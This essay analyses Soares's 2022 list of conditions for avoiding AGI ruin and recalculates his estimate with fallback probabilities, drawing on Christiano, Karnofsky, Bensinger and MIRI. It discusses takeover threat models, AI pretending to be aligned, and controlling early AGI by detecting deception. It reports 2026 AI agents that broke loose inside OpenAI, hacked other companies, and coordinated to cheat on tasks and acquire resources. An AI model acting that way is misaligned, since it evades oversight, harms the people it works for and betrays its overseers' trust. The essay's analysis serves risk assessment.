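|---|---|---|
| Governments don't flail in ways that stop a rescue | Necessary as worded | It covers only interference that prevents success |
| Much of the work happens without an AGI, or the world holds off deploying misaligned AGI | Necessary as worded, if a misaligned AGI is always fatal | If both fail, someone deploys a misaligned AGI too early |
| Researchers perceive every lethal problem in advance | Necessary only in a weaker wording | Each problem needs a solution in time, but nobody has to foresee it |
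| A leading organization accepts a strategy that prevents destruction | Necessary only in a weaker wording | Many smaller steps might add up to the same protection |
| People who see themselves as alignment researchers supply a central input | Necessary only in a weaker wording | Somebody's methods have to work, whatever that person's job title |
| One organization leads by years, or all are cautious | Replaceable | A regulator could enforce the same caution |
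| The bureaucracy can recognize fake solutions | Replaceable | Outside experts could check them |
| The first teams care in the right ways | Probability-raising | Careless teams might still adopt a cheap method that works |
| Staff who see warning signs have social capital | Probability-raising | A legal duty to stop could give them the same power |
| The team doesn't leak early insights | Probability-raising | A shorter lead may still be long enough |
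| The team neither splits up nor leaks AGI technology | Overlapping | Both matter mostly because they use up the lead |
| Researchers work productively | Overlapping | Solving the problems in time already requires it |

The two items that pass as worded pass partly because of how Soares phrased them. "Governments must not flail in ways that prevent success" is hard to deny, but governments are much more likely to meet that requirement than to behave sensibly. Someone who accepts the requirement but estimates the probability of sensible behavior makes the same mistake as the author who needs a power source but estimates the chance of good batteries.

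Perceiving "every single lethal problem" requires success on each one, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose there are twenty such problems, and researchers independently have a 95% chance of perceiving each one early enough. The chance that they perceive all twenty is only 36%. But suppose they survive a missed problem half the time, because a method meant for something else happens to fix it or because they spot it late and still have time. Then the chance that no missed problem is fatal is 0.975²⁰, or 60%. If missed problems are nearly always fatal, that chance stays close to 36%.

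A lead of several years matters because it gives an organization time to be careful. "Enough time" is already an item on the list, so the estimator should keep that item and use the lead as evidence for how likely it is. In the post on three pillars, Lintz imagines a case where the lead makes no difference. Researchers stumble on a complete solution that is easy to adapt and send it to every laboratory in the world, and one of the competing companies deploys an aligned AGI despite poor leadership and fierce competition. Lintz thinks a success this large is unlikely, so the fallback probability is above zero but perhaps not by much.

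Leaks also do harm by reducing the time available. Soares gives the example of having three years to figure out alignment after reaching AGI instead of six months. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a similar case in a November 2026 interview. According to the summary in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence during its development, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. This is a good argument that secrecy is very valuable, but it doesn't show that success is impossible after a leak, since alignment methods might still work in a world that can't slow down.

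Events in 2026 bear on the item about warning signs. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since the book of that name, recounts that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI didn't give even a partial account until the end of July. People have therefore survived at least one set of warning signs that an organization handled slowly, which rules out the strictest reading of the item, that missing any sign is fatal. Their survival is much weaker evidence about the systems Soares is worried about, because the agents of 2026 weren't capable enough to take over the world.

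### Whether a rogue AI has to win

A commenter called titotal objected that the list assumes, without saying so, that an early rogue AI will defeat humanity with a probability near 100%. Titotal thinks the true probability is quite low. Titotal also pointed out that an alignment problem isn't automatically an existential risk, because an AI might do things people don't want without causing human extinction.

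The premise is really a claim about all the fallback probabilities at once. If a misaligned AGI sometimes loses, people can fail every item on the list and survive. Suppose the whole list has a 3% chance of holding and guarantees success if it does, and that whenever it fails, a misaligned AGI tries to take over and wins with probability w. Then

P(ruin) = 0.97 × w

With w at 90%, ruin is 87% likely. To keep ruin above 90%, w has to be at least 93%, so we need to be about as confident in the unstated premise as in the conclusion. But w has to cover every attempt within our lifetimes. If the first rogue AI has a 60% chance of winning and humanity learns nothing from beating it, the chance that at least one of three such attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%.

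Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied that humans are poor at science and engineering. Evolution never selected for those abilities, and the average person can't multiply two eight-digit numbers mentally in under a second, a simple task for a machine. He also cites the board game Go, where only a year passed between the first time an AI beat a professional and the last time a professional beat the best AI. AlphaGo Zero overtook some 2,500 years of human study after about 72 hours of playing against itself. He guesses that the world already has more than enough computing power to run AGI.

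Bensinger grants that Go is a strong hint rather than proof. Go has fixed rules and a program can play millions of games against itself, whereas someone trying to take over the world has to deal with factories, armies and other people's plans. But progress since 2022 supports his claim that AI can overtake people at technical work. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model as nation-state level.

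His conclusion is also more modest than the premise titotal attacked. He argues that *at least one* early AGI will be capable enough to defeat humans if they haven't solved alignment. An AGI counts as early if it is built within five years of the first system that could do all the work of human engineers in some hard science. Weaker systems could therefore try first and fail, so it matters whether those failures would lead to a serious response. Another commenter, RAB, listed a warning followed by a huge effort among the possibilities missing from Soares's model. RAB also mentioned that AGI might be further away than Soares thinks, or might grow in capability slowly.

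Lintz avoids titotal's objection by stating the premise explicitly. His model assumes that deploying unaligned AGI means doom, because people won't be able to stop it and it won't happen to have values that let them live. A reader who doubts this can see which assumption to change. One commenter on his post suggested supposing that people keep the first generation or two of AGI under control, perhaps by restricting what it does or by detecting most of its deception. Cybersecurity and the ability to fight a power-seeking system would then become pillars too.

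### Partial success and luck

Soares's items either hold or fail, while Lintz describes three levels for each of his pillars. Partial technical success, for instance, means that a talented group finds a solution a few months or years after the first organization could have deployed AGI. Researchers in that world might fail Soares's requirement to see the problems far enough in advance, but they can still succeed if everyone waits for them. In one of Lintz's scenarios, a few leading laboratories cooperate and hold off on deploying AGI for a year under growing pressure, and then a solution arrives that outsiders can verify.

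Another scenario starts almost the same way but ends in disaster. Two years pass without a solution, and China, fearing a world dominated by the United States, copies a leading laboratory's model and deploys it. Lintz labels the outcome of modest success on all three pillars "unclear", which fits a chance between zero and one.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, goes further, giving humanity more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grows and makes no surprising discoveries. He calls this "success without dignity", a play on "death with dignity", the strategy Yudkowsky announced for MIRI on April 1, 2022. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes that announcement as ostensibly an April Fool's joke.

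In his story, the first AI systems with roughly human abilities might turn out not to have ambitious goals of their own, partly through luck. Companies could improve the odds with fairly simple measures, such as training some AIs to argue that others are dangerous, or testing systems with inputs designed to make them misbehave. They might run those tests mainly to avoid lawsuits. People would then use these systems to do an enormous amount of alignment research, and to spread safe AI so widely that safe systems far outnumber misaligned ones.

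This world fails many of Soares's items. Its organizations contain many reckless people, its security is imperfect, and nobody has foreseen every problem. Karnofsky responds that most successful human projects, such as the eradication of smallpox, look messy up close. He thinks each of the main objections he has heard is plausible but less than 50% likely to be right. But if three objections were independent and each had a 40% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are wrong would be only 22%.

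He also expected the situation to get worse as developers trained AI more on results and less on predicting human text. The agents that Yudkowsky and colleagues describe in 2026 coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, so the lucky first step now looks harder to count on. Karnofsky nevertheless became more hopeful, or at least more willing to give a high probability of success. He later told Robert Wiblin in an interview that there was a roughly even chance of things going well even if humanity stays reckless, but stressed that people are taking far more risk than they should.

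If that is right, good behavior by the organizations can't be close to strictly necessary. The chance of success in a careful world is at most 100%, so a 50% chance in a reckless one gives a fallback ratio of at least 0.5. With the earlier figure of 10%, the ratio could be as low as 0.1.

### Christiano's disagreements

Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) appeared about five weeks before Soares's post. It responds to a longer list by Yudkowsky, *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which Soares says he mostly agrees with. Several of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky apply directly to Soares's items, though Christiano is no optimist by ordinary standards. He thinks humanity would have very little chance of keeping control of its future if incredibly powerful unaligned systems were running on a server farm. He also thinks the world may well respond unproductively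 even if everyone agrees about the danger, and that no existing alignment plan has a particularly high chance of working without a lot of revision.

Yudkowsky often argues that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. Christiano agrees, but rejects the claim that they can't learn anything from experiments and failures beforehand. He says researchers can study small models of alignment failures and try to meet standards for understanding a network's internals that they can't yet meet. He also thinks they can study in advance how an AI might pretend to be aligned, which would hide its other problems. Failing to solve this is fatal whatever else they missed, but solving it lets them see the other problems and work on those. On this view "every single lethal problem" still needs a solution, but people can solve some of them one after another, and solving the first makes them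 more likely to solve the later ones.

Christiano also rejects the idea that survival depends on a "pivotal act", a single decisive use of AI that ends the danger. Aligned AI could reduce the risk in many smaller ways, such as speeding up alignment research, demonstrating convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, or taking up the opportunities that an unaligned system would have used to grow. If so, no leading organization needs to know and accept a single strategy for saving the world. He doubts that surviving worlds have the kind of plan Yudkowsky is looking for.

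Soares requires much of the research to be done without an AGI to study, unless the world can wait. Christiano expects an option between these two, because he thinks AI systems will help substantially with alignment research before they become catastrophically dangerous. By 2026 Christiano was relying heavily on this help. Patel reports that he gives no single current approach more than a 50% chance of letting people control a superintelligence, and hopes that AI systems will find the answer while they are rapidly improving.

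"No single approach has better than even odds" is compatible with a good chance overall. Christiano wrote in 2022 that hopes for alignment, like fears about it, can be disjunctive. Three independent approaches at 40% each would give a 78% chance that at least one works. Real approaches probably share weaknesses, though, so 78% is too high for them.

Christiano's argument counts against only some of Soares's headings. He thinks people can learn from experiments but aren't forced to, because companies can build valuable AI products without solving alignment. He says this makes the institutional problem "vastly harder" but affects the scientific one much less. A critic who cites Christiano to demote the technical items from necessary to merely helpful should therefore be cautious about citing him to demote the organizational ones.

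Christiano's recent estimates are alarming. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports his estimate of about 10% for a single year, whereas Soares's 90% covers a lifetime. A constant, independent risk of 10% a year would pass 90% after 22 years, although Christiano doesn't say that the risk will stay constant. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he puts the chance of disaster at 50% if developers press ahead as fast as they can. Like Karnofsky's even odds, this estimate implies that caution is extremely valuable but has a fallback ratio of about 0.5 or more.

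### What MIRI has kept and changed

MIRI is still deeply pessimistic about building superintelligence soon. Yudkowsky and Soares write in their 2025 book, as quoted by The Decoder, that everyone on Earth "will die" if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques. In September 2026, Soares called this "the most likely outcome" in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*.

Those two wordings imply different fallback probabilities. If someone builds the technology this way, "everyone will die" means there is no chance of survival, while "the most likely outcome" leaves some chance, though Soares doesn't say how large.

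Both claims are also conditional, unlike the 90% figure from 2022. Someone who thinks ruin is 97% likely if people build superintelligence, and that people are safe otherwise, must think there is at least a 93% chance that they build it to keep the total above 90%. A person could agree with the whole book and still reject the 2022 figure because they expect governments to stop the technology in time.

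*The Problem*, by Bensinger and colleagues, also makes titotal's missing premise explicit. One of its five key points is that building superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous, so readers can now examine that claim separately. But the claim is about superintelligence, which substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, so it is easier to defend than the claim that any early rogue AGI would win.

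The route to success has changed most. The 2022 list describes a world in which a careful organization builds an aligned AGI and uses it to prevent disaster. According to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), MIRI worked mainly on technical research toward safe AI from 2000 to about 2022, then turned to raising the alarm. It now campaigns for a worldwide halt. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) says that its governance team compared four scenarios and found that only a halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophic harm. The team has drafted a sample treaty to show that a halt is possible.

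At least while it lasts, a halt makes most of the 2022 list unnecessary, including a leading organization with a strategy for deploying AGI and a bureaucracy that can recognize a fake alignment solution. The estimate should therefore include it as a separate route. A halt has its own requirements, including enough political will and a way to catch violators. Calling the other three scenarios unacceptably risky doesn't mean success in them is impossible. Nearly everyone would find a 30% risk of extinction unacceptable, but it would still leave a 70% chance of survival.

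MIRI has also become more careful about how much the form of the argument proves. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Bensinger gives ten reasons for pessimism and adds that not all of them have to be true for the risk to be high. He doesn't consider "ruin is disjunctive" a conclusive argument, because NASA usually succeeds at launching rockets even though many things have to go right at once. A rocket with 1,000 independent critical parts, each 99.99% reliable, works about 90% of the time. The comparison is unfavorable for AI because engineers can test rocket parts repeatedly, while Bensinger expects complex new software to fail in dozens of unexpected ways.

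### Recalculating the estimate

Soares gives no probability for any individual item, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose each of his three headings independently has a 30% chance of holding, and success is certain if all three do. If all three are necessary, the chance of success is 0.3³, or 2.7%.

Demoting a heading with a fallback ratio of 0.3 raises its factor in the product from 0.3 to 0.51, and dropping it raises the factor to 1. The last column of the table adds a 5% chance that people avoid the alignment problem altogether, so a result of x becomes 0.05 + 0.95x. That 5% might represent a 10% chance of a worldwide halt and a 50% chance of success after it.

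| Treatment of the three headings | Chance of success | With a 5% floor |
|---|---|---|
| All strictly necessary | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| One demoted, r = 0.3 | 4.6% | 9.4% |
| Two demoted, r = 0.3 | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| One dropped | 9.0% | 13.6% |
| All demoted, r = 0.3 | 13.3% | 17.6% |
| All demoted, r = 0.5 | 27.5% | 31.1% |

Soares's figure of a more than 90% chance of ruin holds wherever the chance of success is below 10%. Judging by the list alone, correcting any one heading doesn't overturn that figure, even if the critic shows that the heading is completely irrelevant. Reclassifying two headings as merely helpful, with a ratio of 0.3, doesn't overturn it either, but reclassifying all three at that ratio does. With all three reclassified at a ratio of 0.5, the chance of success is ten times the strict figure. Ruin is still more likely than success in every row of the table.

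The floor makes the 90% figure easier to overturn. With it, demoting one heading leaves the probability of ruin at 90.6%, and any larger correction in the table brings it below 90%. If all three headings have the same fallback ratio, ruin stays above 90% as long as that ratio is below about 0.23 without the floor, or about 0.11 with it. Karnofsky's and Christiano's even odds for a reckless world would put the ratio for at least the organizational heading well above both limits.

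The trade-off Soares describes leads to a smaller correction. Suppose that in 5 of the 30 percentage points for technical alignment, the solution is so good that the other two headings no longer matter. The probability of success is then 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 7.3%. So he can consistently accept that the items trade off and still expect ruin with more than 90% probability, provided that such solutions are rare. Adding the 5% floor would raise the probability of success to about 12%.

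The starting figure of 30% matters as much as the classification. At 46% for each heading, strict multiplication gives 9.7%, just low enough for Soares's conclusion, and demoting one heading with r = 0.3 raises the result to 13.2%. At 10% each, demoting all three with the same ratio gives only 5.1%. A critic who accepts very low probabilities for the headings therefore also has to argue for high fallback ratios. If the headings tend to hold or fail together, as Soares believes, the strict figure is higher and each correction raises it by a smaller factor.

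None of these rows includes the chance that the whole model is wrong, which Soares lists as a source of hope. Bensinger's 2023 post reproduces an exchange on this between Yudkowsky and Aryeh Englander, in which Englander argued that the possibility that more optimistic models are right should lower the estimated risk. If the strict list gives a 97.3% chance of ruin and the alternatives average 50%, keeping the overall estimate above 90% requires at least 85% confidence in the strict list.

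Yudkowsky answered that optimists would exist in every possible world, including the doomed ones, so their existence is no evidence of safety. He compared them to people with many different theories of why a first flying machine should fly easily. The obstacles to flight remain however many such people there are. This is a fair reason not to judge safety by the number of optimists. But Englander was asking how Yudkowsky could be so sure that his own model was right, and a person can't reach 85% confidence in a model just by discounting the people who disagree with it.
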